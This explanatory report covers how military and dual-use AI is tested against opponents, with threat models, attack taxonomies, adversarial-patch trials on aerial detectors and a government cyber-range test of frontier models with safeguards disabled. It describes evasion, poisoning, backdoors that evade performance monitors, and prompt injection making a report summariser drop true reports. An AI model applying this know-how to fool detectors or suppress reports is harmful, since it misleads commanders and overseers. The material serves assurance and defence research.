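# Designing, testing and assuring military and dual-use AI against an active opponent

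## What changes when an opponent wants the system to fail

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as picking out vehicles in an image, steering a drone or sorting intelligence reports. Most of it now comes from machine learning, in which developers fit a model to many examples instead of writing out rules. They then test the model on further examples, and the share it gets right becomes the main figure quoted for the product. That figure holds only while the system keeps meeting the same kinds of example in roughly the same proportions. In war, an opponent, meaning anyone trying to make the system fail, has a reason to change them, and can hide from its sensors, jam its links, corrupt its data or write the text it reads. A contested environment is one in which an opponent can interfere with sensors,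 communications, data, software or operators.

The systems fall roughly into three kinds. Perception and autonomy software runs on a vehicle and turns camera, thermal or radar data into detections and sometimes into steering commands. Decision-support software, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, which features in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, helps headquarters staff combine reports, rank targets or allocate units. Agents built on language models have more freedom. The model receives a goal, chooses which databases to query and which tools to run, and keeps a memory from one step to the next. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and put options before commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation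 of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers cannot fix all of such an agent's inputs in advance, because the agent selects some of its sources while it runs. The kinds overlap, since an agent may do decision support, but the distinction is useful because an opponent reaches each of them by a different route. For example, a driver can change what a drone detects by parking somewhere else, and anyone who can write something an agent will fetch has a way to influence that agent.

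### Natural shift and chosen shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, calls it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data.

An AI system can fail badly even when nobody is trying to make it fail. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental target recogniser that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in late 2021. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy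 at 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, and he found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the errors. His worry was justified, because an operator who relied on the program's own estimate would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European robustness standards, makes the usual distinction between natural robustness, which concerns disturbances that arise by themselves, and adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation. One product can need both. In an example from *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a target recogniser that excels in clear weather may fail in fog, which occurs naturally, or against camouflage, which an opponent chooses.

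The data alone may not show whether a shift is natural or chosen by an opponent. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates several forms of shift. In some the inputs change while the task stays the same, and in others the base rates of the answers change, or the relation between input and answer does. It defines adversarial shift by the presence of an agent who picks the inputs in order to cause errors. If more vehicles shelter under trees in a hot summer, the model meets what *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) calls subgroup shift, a change in the balance of groups between training and testing. If a commander orders the same vehicles under the same trees because a drone finds them less easily there, the images may be identical. The summer will end whether or not anyone retrains the model, but the commander wants to exploit the model's weak spots and can look for another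 once the developers have repaired one.

An opponent can find a detector's weak spot without access to its software or any knowledge of machine learning. A squad of Marines needed neither when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, tested a system from its Squad X programme that was designed to identify human beings. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Within a day, the Marines had worked out that the best approach was not to look human. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid in a cardboard box and another disguised himself as a fir tree. None of the eight Marines was detected, according to DARPA's deputy director Phil Root in PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023). This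 is one anecdote about one detector, and a newer detector may well cope with a box.

Some people in the arms trade draw the same boundary. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted in Air Force Times, considers autonomous targeting effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". The remark is more credible than most product claims because a manufacturer has little to gain from admitting such a limit.

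### The drone and the tree line

Suppose that a reconnaissance drone finds vehicles with a camera and a thermal sensor. The drone is invented, and so are all of its figures. Its developers test it on 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 stand on open ground and 100 along tree lines. It misses 2% of the vehicles on open ground, which is 18, and 32% of those along tree lines, which is 32. Altogether it misses 50 vehicles in 1,000, so its average miss rate is 5%:

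$$0.90 \times 2\% + 0.10 \times 32\% = 5\%$$

Now the opponent moves every vehicle to the tree line, and the drone misses 32% of them. Nobody has attacked the software, and the test report is still accurate for the vehicles it covered.

Two formulas describe the gap. The average-case risk of a model is

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's learned settings, $x$ for an input (what the two sensors record) and $y$ for the correct answer (a vehicle is there). $P$ is the distribution of test cases, with nine vehicles on open ground for each one along a tree line, and $(x,y)\sim P$ means a case drawn at random from it. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a missed vehicle and 0 for a found one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws, so the risk is the miss rate, 0.05.

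The worst-case risk is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\,]$$

$\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all distributions that the opponent could bring about, $Q$ is any one of them, and $\max$ selects the one with the highest average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the case in which $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible mixture of a few known groups. Write $g$ for a group, $P_g$ for the distribution of cases within it and $q_g$ for its share of the mixture, where the shares are never negative and add up to 1. The risk under any mixture is then an average of the group risks, weighted by the shares. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture puts everything into the worst group:

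$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\,]$$

For the drone this is the larger of 0.02 and 0.32.

The answer depends heavily on what goes into $\mathcal{Q}$. Vehicles sometimes have to cross open ground, and an opponent who can move only half of those in the open ends up with 55% of the total along the tree line. The invented drone then misses 18.5%. The miss rate could also exceed 32%. If the crews throw nets over their vehicles too, they create a group that the test set never contained, and the formula can't account for it. However, Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad $\mathcal{Q}$ can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to implausible distributions. Deciding what belongs in the set is a judgement about the opponent, so engineers write a threat model, a statement of what the opponent wants, knows, can reach and can spend.

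Gaps of this size occur in real models too. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, so that most training pictures showed a bird in front of its usual scenery. Only 56 of the 4,795 training examples showed a waterbird on land. With ordinary training, a network classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Training for the worst group instead, with a strong penalty to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly, raised accuracy in that group to 84.6% while the average stayed at 96.6%. The networks are old now and the experiment had no opponent, but it shows that a model can have good average accuracy and still do badly on one group, and that part of the gap comes from how developers train the model.

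### How much weight the worst case deserves

Much early security research on image models concentrated on tiny, carefully computed changes to a picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that few real opponents would bother with these. For example, subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it takes effort and expertise and may not work on the road, while anyone can knock the sign over. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the opponent changes nothing and hopes to benefit from an error the model makes anyway. The driver under the trees improves on this slightly by choosing conditions in which errors are common.

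Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which raises the ordinary error rate should count as making a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, takes a different view in a separate subsection. He argues that an ordinary test set need not resemble the conditions of use, and that it is usually unrealistic to assume an attacker is either never or always present, so the value of a defence depends on how often attacks occur. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

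The same sum works for the drone. Take a second invented detector that misses 8% of vehicles on open ground and 12% along tree lines, which gives an average of 8.4% on the original test set. Let $p$ be the share of missions on which the opponent has moved everything to the tree line, with an equal number of vehicles on each mission. The two detectors miss equally many vehicles when

$$5(1-p) + 32p = 8.4(1-p) + 12p$$

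which gives $p \approx 0.145$, or about one mission in seven. Below that the original detector is better, and above it the second one is. A buyer who compares only the averages will choose the original every time.

Goodfellow's framing seems more useful for military buyers, provided they don't treat $p$ as fixed, because an opponent who learns that hiding works will hide more often. Military planners have modelled this kind of response without machine learning. In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), the opponent observes the defender's placement of assets with some probability and, if rational, shifts its effort towards the most exposed locations. The planner therefore optimises the placement, works out the opponent's reply and repeats both steps until the placement settles. The same reasoning favours the drone's second detector more than the break-even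 figure suggests. Moving from open ground to the tree line gains the opponent 30 percentage points against the original detector but only 4 against the second, so the opponent has less reason to move when facing the second.

The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a significant advantage if the opponent must commit to a method first, because the defender can collect samples of that method and train on them. A military that fields a fixed model loses that advantage, at least until the next update.

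### Testing, red teams and assurance cases

Armed forces tested equipment under realistic conditions long before machine learning. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specification and contract terms. In operational testing, representative users try to accomplish a mission with it under conditions as close as possible to combat. The US Air Force traditionally kept the two phases separate and sent a system that failed operational testing back to the developmental phase. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that this boundary had become unclear for AI, where developers keep retraining a model after its release. If the drone's (invented) specification allows a miss rate of 6%, the drone passes developmental testing comfortably. An operational test would expose the problem only if the opposing side were free to park under the trees.

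A red team is a group authorized to imitate an opponent to find and demonstrate weaknesses. The Marines with the cardboard box played this role, though they were not called a red team. By the time of the 2023 study, the Pentagon's office for operational testing had used red teams for cyber security for several years, but it was not running any specifically for AI.

An assurance case sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. For the drone, the claim might be that it misses no more than 6% of vehicles in the field, supported by the test on 1,000 vehicles. The argument has to be that vehicles in the field will stand where the test vehicles stood. If an opponent moves them, that argument no longer holds, although the test results are still correct. Richard and colleagues find the same weakness in assurance cases for agents, because an agent's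 memory, tools and sources can change after the test without anyone declaring a new version.

### Why civil products assume a weaker opponent

Dual-use AI has both civil and military uses. Companies often build it for the civil market, and military customers adapt it later. Armed forces have good reason to buy it, because car makers and other manufacturers have already tested much of the underlying engineering to high standards of dependability. According to *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, these standards are often as demanding as those for defence platforms. The paper nevertheless rejects the idea that technology proven in civil use is automatically ready for defence. Civil developers design for faults and bad weather, but an opponent can search for the input conditions that testing did not cover.

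Some civil products, such as spam filters and malware detectors, also face opponents every day. But Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors knowing that a motivated attacker could fool them, in settings where the financial incentive to try is weak. This is sensible against criminals, who will go elsewhere if an attack is unprofitable. A state at war, however, does not need to profit from an attack, and it may be able to buy the same commercial product and practise on it.

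Other civilian assumptions fail for more ordinary reasons. Many commercial tools for monitoring and retraining models assume a constant, fast connection to the cloud, which the National Academies committee did not expect most Air Force operations to have, especially in a conflict. Training data are also harder to get, because few people can photograph Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every angle, as a car company can photograph pedestrians.

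Many civil systems stop when they meet conditions they can't handle, which is usually the safe choice. Sofia and colleagues point out that in defence inaction can itself be a mission failure, so continuing in a degraded state is often preferable. An opponent can also exploit an automatic stop. If the drone returns to base whenever its sensors disagree, an opponent can turn it back by making them disagree, without having to fool it about the vehicles.

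## Writing the threat model

A threat model sets out who is likely to attack a system and how much effort the attack would take. Developers need this information to decide, for example, whether a drone should turn back when its sensors disagree, since an opponent may have caused the disagreement. They need to write the threat model before they choose defences or tests, because an attack that nobody has written down rarely gets a budget for either.

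### From the opponent's goal to the harm

A threat model starts with the opponent's goal, stated in terms of the mission. "Make the detector fail" is too vague, because an opponent trying to move twenty vehicles through a valley needs missed detections, while one trying to draw attention away from the valley needs false ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study, describes three possible results of corrupting an AI system: wrong or missing output, loss of the system's use, and exposure of hidden information such as training data. Jamming the drone's radio link, for example, can make the system unusable without causing any detection errors.

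The next entry is access, meaning the points where the opponent can affect the system, which security engineers call the attack surface. An AI product has all the attack surface of ordinary software, including its networks, user accounts and suppliers. The committee adds the training data, any later retraining and the scene in front of the sensor. For example, if developers retrain the drone's model on images from its own flights, the opponent can influence the training data by staging what the drone sees.

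The next element is the opponent's knowledge of the model, which has its own part below because it affects test results so much. The budget covers money, skilled people, equipment and the number of attempts the opponent can make. The number of attempts often matters more than the money. A crew may lose its vehicle if a new disguise fails, but someone whose misleading message fails can send another.

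Time to adapt is the delay between a new defence and the opponent's answer to it. It is most informative when compared with the time developers take to release an update. Suppose that crews need four days to discover that their nets no longer work against a new version and to find something better, and that developers release a version every 90 days (both figures are invented). Each improvement then lasts for only four of those 90 days. In network security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and expected AI to reduce it further.

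The last entry is the harm to the mission if the attack works. A missed vehicle does little harm if another aircraft checks the road an hour later, but much more if a convoy drives down that road because the drone found nothing. The National Academies committee points out that a detector may be one part of a larger targeting system, and that how engineers connect the parts can give the opponent more or fewer opportunities.

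### Names for the attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a common vocabulary in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The taxonomy separates predictive models, such as the drone's detector, from generative ones, such as language models.

For predictive models NIST lists three categories:

- Evasion changes what a fielded model perceives so that it errs.
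- Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model before anyone fields it. One form plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model itself.

NIST sorts attacks on generative models into supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. Supply-chain attacks tamper with the models, data or software that a developer takes from others. In direct prompting, the person using the model tries to get past its restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, usually shortened to prompt injection, someone else places text in material the model will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. NIST also sorts attacks by objective: loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy and, for generative models, misuse.

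MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of network intrusions. It arranges techniques by the stage of an operation they serve, from reconnaissance to the final effect, and includes case studies. A team can use NIST's taxonomy to name an attack, and ATLAS to lay out the steps leading up to it and look for a place to interrupt them. For the drone, the steps might be a break-in at a contractor, the theft of the model and a paint scheme designed against it. A team that thought only about the detector would list the paint scheme and miss the two earlier steps.

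Neither catalogue can replace a threat model. Both cover attacks on AI, so a team that only works through their entries can easily leave out smoke, decoys and radio jamming.

### What the opponent knows

Testers usually assume the attacker has one of three levels of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge (a "white-box" test) has the model's architecture and learned settings, and can calculate which inputs will mislead it. One with partial knowledge ("grey-box") might know the type of model or have data similar to its training data. One with no knowledge ("black-box") can only present inputs and watch the outputs, if they are visible.

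An opponent who knows more can still do everything that a less informed one could. Write $m(a)$ for the drone's miss rate under attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of attacks that an opponent with a given level of knowledge can find. Then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{none}}} m(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{partial}}} m(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{full}}} m(a)$$

Testers see only the worst attack they managed to find, so every result is a lower bound on these maxima. If a full-knowledge test gives a less severe result than a no-knowledge test of the same system, the testers probably ran the full-knowledge test badly.

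Suppose testers paint vehicles on open ground with an adversarial pattern, a design optimised to mislead a drone's vision model. In this invented example, the drone misses 2% of the vehicles when they are unpainted. With the paint, it misses 6% when the testers know nothing about the model, 15% when they know its type and 45% when they have a copy. The 6% figure, which a supplier would prefer to quote, may be about right for an opponent who has never handled the drone. But 39 percentage points of the drone's protection then depend on secrecy, which may end when a drone crashes in territory the opponent holds. The 45% figure may overstate the threat, because it doesn't show whether any real opponent could achieve that rate. A sensible threat model includes both figures and the event that would move the opponent from one to the other.

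Limited access to a model also hinders an opponent less than it might seem. The National Academies committee warns that an opponent who can run many inputs through a model may reconstruct some of its training data, and so learn where the model is weak. An opponent who has bought the same commercial product has plenty of time to try this.

### Ranking attacks by cost and effect

A long list of attacks needs to be ranked, and the simplest way is to estimate the resources the opponent would need for each attack and what they would gain from it, measured by its effect on the mission.

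In the example of the twenty vehicles in the valley, we assume that headquarters can follow up only ten detections per mission, such as by sending another aircraft, and picks them at random because all detections look alike. Normally the drone finds an average of 19.6 vehicles, and headquarters follows up ten. All figures in the table are invented.

| Opponent's method | Cost per mission | Effect on the drone | Real vehicles followed up |
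|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Misses 2% | 10 |
| Park along the tree line | $1,000 | Misses 32% | about 10 |
| Smoke | $8,000 | Misses 70% | about 6 |
| Jam the link | $15,000 | No detections arrive on 60% of missions | 4 |
| Twenty decoys | $20,000 | Half of all detections are false | 5 |
| Optimised pattern | $60,000 | Misses 15%, because the thermal sensor still works | about 10 |

Jamming has the largest effect, but smoke is better value, sparing five vehicles per $10,000 against four for jamming. The pattern comes last because it triples the cost of the decoys and spares almost no vehicles. The drone still finds 17 vehicles, more than the ten that headquarters can follow up.

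For the same reason, parking under the tree line is almost worthless on its own here, though it looked very damaging when the miss rate was the only measure. It becomes useful when combined with decoys. If the real vehicles park under the trees while decoys stand in the open, the drone reports about 13.6 real vehicles and 19.6 false ones, and headquarters follows up only 4.1 of the real ones. The team should therefore start by ranking single attacks, then also try the cheap ones in pairs.

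Whatever the numbers, smoke, decoys and jamming require no knowledge of the model and will probably work on its next version too. An optimised pattern has to keep working at different distances and angles and through weather and mud, and how well it does so has to be tested. But a pattern that works gives no warning, whereas a smoke screen reveals that something is behind it. The pattern's design is also paid for only once, so the cost per vehicle falls as more are painted. If the $60,000 consists of $50,000 for the design and $500 to paint each of twenty vehicles, an army that paints 1,000 vehicles pays $11,000 for every twenty.

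Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, studied this comparison in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic work had implied. Such attacks required a lot of knowledge and were hard to deliver in the field. An opponent often had cheaper and more effective methods that did not exploit machine learning.

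The National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion a year later, finding that familiar threats, such as software flaws, insiders and compromised suppliers, often outweigh the new ones that come with AI. But it also expected attacks on AI to evolve rapidly, as network attacks did in the early 2000s. DARPA has since set up a programme, SABER, to test battlefield AI against such attacks. RAND's ordering still seems right for a drone over a valley. Its argument about knowledge is weaker now, because a network intrusion can supply that knowledge, and intrusions are getting easier.

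### How AI changes the opponent's costs

The best public evidence on that cost is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It describes a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's earlier simulation, The Last Ones, represented a small, weakly defended network, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed it by April. Zero Energy's designers planted no route for an intruder to find. They spent five months on the simulation and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

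Each model started with a network connection but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

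Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network, though they are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$). They are much weaker evidence about other networks, and AISI lists several reasons for caution:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was responding to alarms.
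- One group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start.

The last of these affects what the test measured. AISI had intended the models to start outside, but acknowledges that they began from "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what a model can do after a partial break-in, but little about whether it could have broken in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. The access entry in a threat model can matter as much as the attacker's skill.

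AISI, however, regards the results as a minimum, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he added that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. Costs also fell in a second evaluation, the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where successful runs were substantially cheaper than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text.

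Opponents without access to these models may soon have similar ones. In an earlier comparison, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027 and advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

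According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The threat model's entries for the drone's opponent under goal and harm can therefore stand for years, while those under budget, time to adapt and knowledge need a date and an early review. Knowledge belongs on that list because an opponent who can enter a contractor's network on a small budget may come away with the detector itself, which in the invented test raises the pattern's miss rate from 15% to 45%. AISI's test shows that the design of a pattern may no longer have to start from guesswork, but not that AI makes patterns work better in the field.

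### Two short threat models

The table gives threat models for the drone and for an invented staff tool, a language model that condenses 300 reports a day into one page for a commander. All the details are invented.

| | Reconnaissance drone | Report summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move twenty vehicles through a valley without follow-up | Keep a river crossing off the commander's page for one day |
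| Access | The scene, the radio link and the contractor's network | Public posts, intercepted messages and tips from informants, all of which feed the reports |
| Knowledge | Partial now, full after a capture or a theft | None of the tool's settings, but the same commercial language model is on sale |
| Budget | $20,000 per mission, and a failed attempt may cost vehicles | Two people and a few hundred dollars, with almost unlimited attempts |
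| Time to adapt | Four days | A few hours |
| Harm | A convoy meets vehicles that headquarters believed were elsewhere | The commander leaves the crossing unguarded |
| Attacks to examine first | Smoke, jamming, and decoys combined with the tree line | False reports, a flood of trivial reports, prompt injection |
| Review | After any loss of a drone, or in six months | After any change of language model, or in three months |

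False reports are the summariser's equivalent of smoke. An opponent can send three false reports of a crossing ten kilometres away, with no special wording, and a tool that works perfectly will pass them on. Prompt injection also belongs on the list because it can make the tool suppress a true report from a reliable source, which false reports cannot do. The two attacks call for different defences. Checking reports against each other may expose the false ones, but it won't help much if the tool has dropped the report that would have contradicted them.

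### Attacks that the team cannot test

Engineers tend to list the attacks they already know how to run. A team of machine-learning specialists will have software that calculates patterns and small image changes, and it can photograph vehicles along a tree line. It probably has no smoke generator, decoys or permission to jam a radio band. Suppose the drone's team lists only the tree line and the pattern, tests both properly, and finds that headquarters still follows up about ten vehicles under either attack. The team then correctly reports that no listed attack helped the opponent, although smoke, jamming and decoys would each have spared four to six vehicles.

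AISI's network shows that careful people can have this problem too. The abstract of AISI's technical report on the test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as threat-modelled, with a reviewed security design. The models still found routes that its designers had not planted, and the designers had overlooked the fault in their own router. A test with a planted route could only have shown whether a model could find an attack the testers already knew about.

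It helps to list attacks before asking whether the team can test them. People who have hidden vehicles or jammed radios for a living can help with the list, even if they know nothing about machine learning. The team then marks each entry as tested, testable with outside help, or untestable. Backdoors belong partly in the untestable group because the National Academies committee considers it intractable to try every possible trigger. The committee proposes making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring the fielded model for a drop in performance. Testers can simulate a backdoor to check that the monitor detects the drop. But a backdoor that affects only a handful of vehicles may never lower average performance enough to set off an alarm, so the threat model should record it as a risk that somebody has agreed to accept.

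## Designing perception to withstand deception

The drone's threat model includes several ways to deceive its sensors, such as hiding in the tree line, using decoys and painting a pattern on the target. Developers can respond by training the detector differently, adding sensors, combining images taken over time or having the drone report low confidence. Each response has drawbacks, and its value depends on how the deception works.

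### Why a detector can be misled

A detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly its contents resemble the objects the detector was trained to find. In many detectors this is called the objectness score. The software reports a vehicle when the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. Training raises the scores of labelled vehicles and lowers those of everything else, but the model can learn to use any regularity that separates vehicles from background, including the road under them, instead of the features a person would use. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, found that a target's surroundings play an important role in aerial detection.

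Camouflage lowers a detector's score by removing evidence of a vehicle. For example, a net breaks up the vehicle's outline, and shade reduces its contrast. A decoy supplies the same kind of evidence where there is no vehicle, and it might well fool a person looking at the same picture too. An adversarial pattern leaves the vehicle easy for a person to see, but its shapes and colours lower the particular model's score.

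More training pictures of vehicles under camouflage nets should help a model detect them, but they won't help much against a good decoy, because a picture of the decoy may not contain the information needed to tell it from a real vehicle. That information has to come from another source, such as heat or movement.

### What weakens a pattern

A pattern affects the model only through the pixels that reach it. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ covers

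$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Doubling the distance halves the number of pixels in each direction. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed two-metre patterns for images in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a pattern is only about 36 pixels wide. The camera averages away any finer detail.

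Viewing angle matters because a flat roof looks shorter from the side, appearing only a third as deep at 70 degrees from vertical as it does from directly above. Printing also changes the colours, because no printer can reproduce every colour a screen can show. When Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours and measured the result, the colours were about 46% less vivid than specified. Sun, shade and glare then change the printed colours further.

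The same team measured these effects in a simulated city. Of the vehicles that a model locates without the pattern, the attack success rate is the share that it misses with the pattern. One of the models they had designed the pattern against was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as vehicle or something else. From almost directly above, the success rate against this model was 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, the rate fell from 28.9% for views within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. It varied less with time of day, from 10.8% to 17.4%.

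The defender of a high-flying drone can count on distance for protection, but can't count on the limited colours of an opponent's printer. A pattern restricted to colours that the printer could reproduce was stronger than an unrestricted one against three of the six segmentation models with a fixed list of categories.

An opponent painting a real vehicle also does not know which picture the drone will take, so one pattern has to work in many pictures. On 24 simulated images, Shrestha and colleagues compared patterns fitted to a single image with one pattern made for all vehicles, ignoring the limits of printing. Outside the area they covered, the fitted patterns removed 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels from the model's output, and the general pattern removed 6.5%. A picture of a vehicle vanishing from a model's output may therefore be weak evidence of the threat in the field.

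### Trials with real cars

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested printed patterns against detectors for overhead images. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it concluded that the attack was much harder to carry out than under the conditions of earlier studies, and that the real threat might be smaller than those studies had suggested.

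*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patterns inserted into images with patterns on real cars. Woo and Lee took YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and trained it further on more than 25,000 overhead images of cars. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They tried a pattern on the car's roof, three strips around the car, and two strips beside it.

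For the digital tests, they used the average objectness reduction rate:

$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\hat{s}_i}{s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of car $i$ without the pattern, $\hat{s}_i$ is its score with the pattern, and $n$ is the number of cars. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 counts as a reduction of 67%. They also reported mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds cars without reporting other things, across all thresholds. Mean average precision was 56.22% without any pattern. A stronger attack gives a higher reduction and a lower mean average precision.

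| Placement | Score reduction, optimised pattern | Score reduction, random pattern | Precision, optimised pattern | Precision, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| Two sides | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

Woo and Lee conclude from the score reductions that patterns around the car worked best in digital tests. But the roof pattern was already slightly more effective in those tests when measured by precision.

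The figures for real cars come from an earlier experiment, which Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They printed their patterns on paper, fitted them to three cars, and filmed the cars from a tenth floor about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The measure here is the objectness score ratio, the average score with the pattern divided by the average score without it:

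$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{mean score over frames with the pattern}}{\text{mean score over frames without it}}$$

A lower ratio means a stronger attack. For two cars parked in the sun on a side street, the roof pattern gave ratios of 0.251 and 0.285, so it removed a little over 70% of the score, about as much as in the digital test. The strips around the car gave 0.429 and 0.748, so they removed 57% and 25%, far less than the 85.51% in the digital test. The two measures average differently, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof pattern stays aligned with the car, whereas small placement errors or a change of viewpoint alter how the strips line up with it.

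That explanation is plausible, but the reversal is based on two readings for strips, from two cars on one street. The roof pattern also did badly on the same two cars in the car park, where its ratios were 0.509 and 0.746 when filmed from 60 metres. The greater distance may be the reason, but the camera, the scene and the printed design also changed.

Du and colleagues inserted random patterns into digital images for comparison, but filmed the real cars only with an optimised pattern or with nothing. Their physical trials therefore cannot show how much of the drop any sheet of paper on the roof would have caused.

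### Controls of the same size

Shrestha and colleagues built their study around this comparison. They tested eleven models, one of them with three text descriptions of a car, which makes thirteen test conditions. In each condition they also tested a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size and in the same place as the pattern. Subtracting the control's success rate from the pattern's gives the net effect of the optimised design.

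The results for the four detectors, with the printable pattern, were as follows:

| Detector | Lost with the pattern | Lost with the ordinary marking | Net effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |
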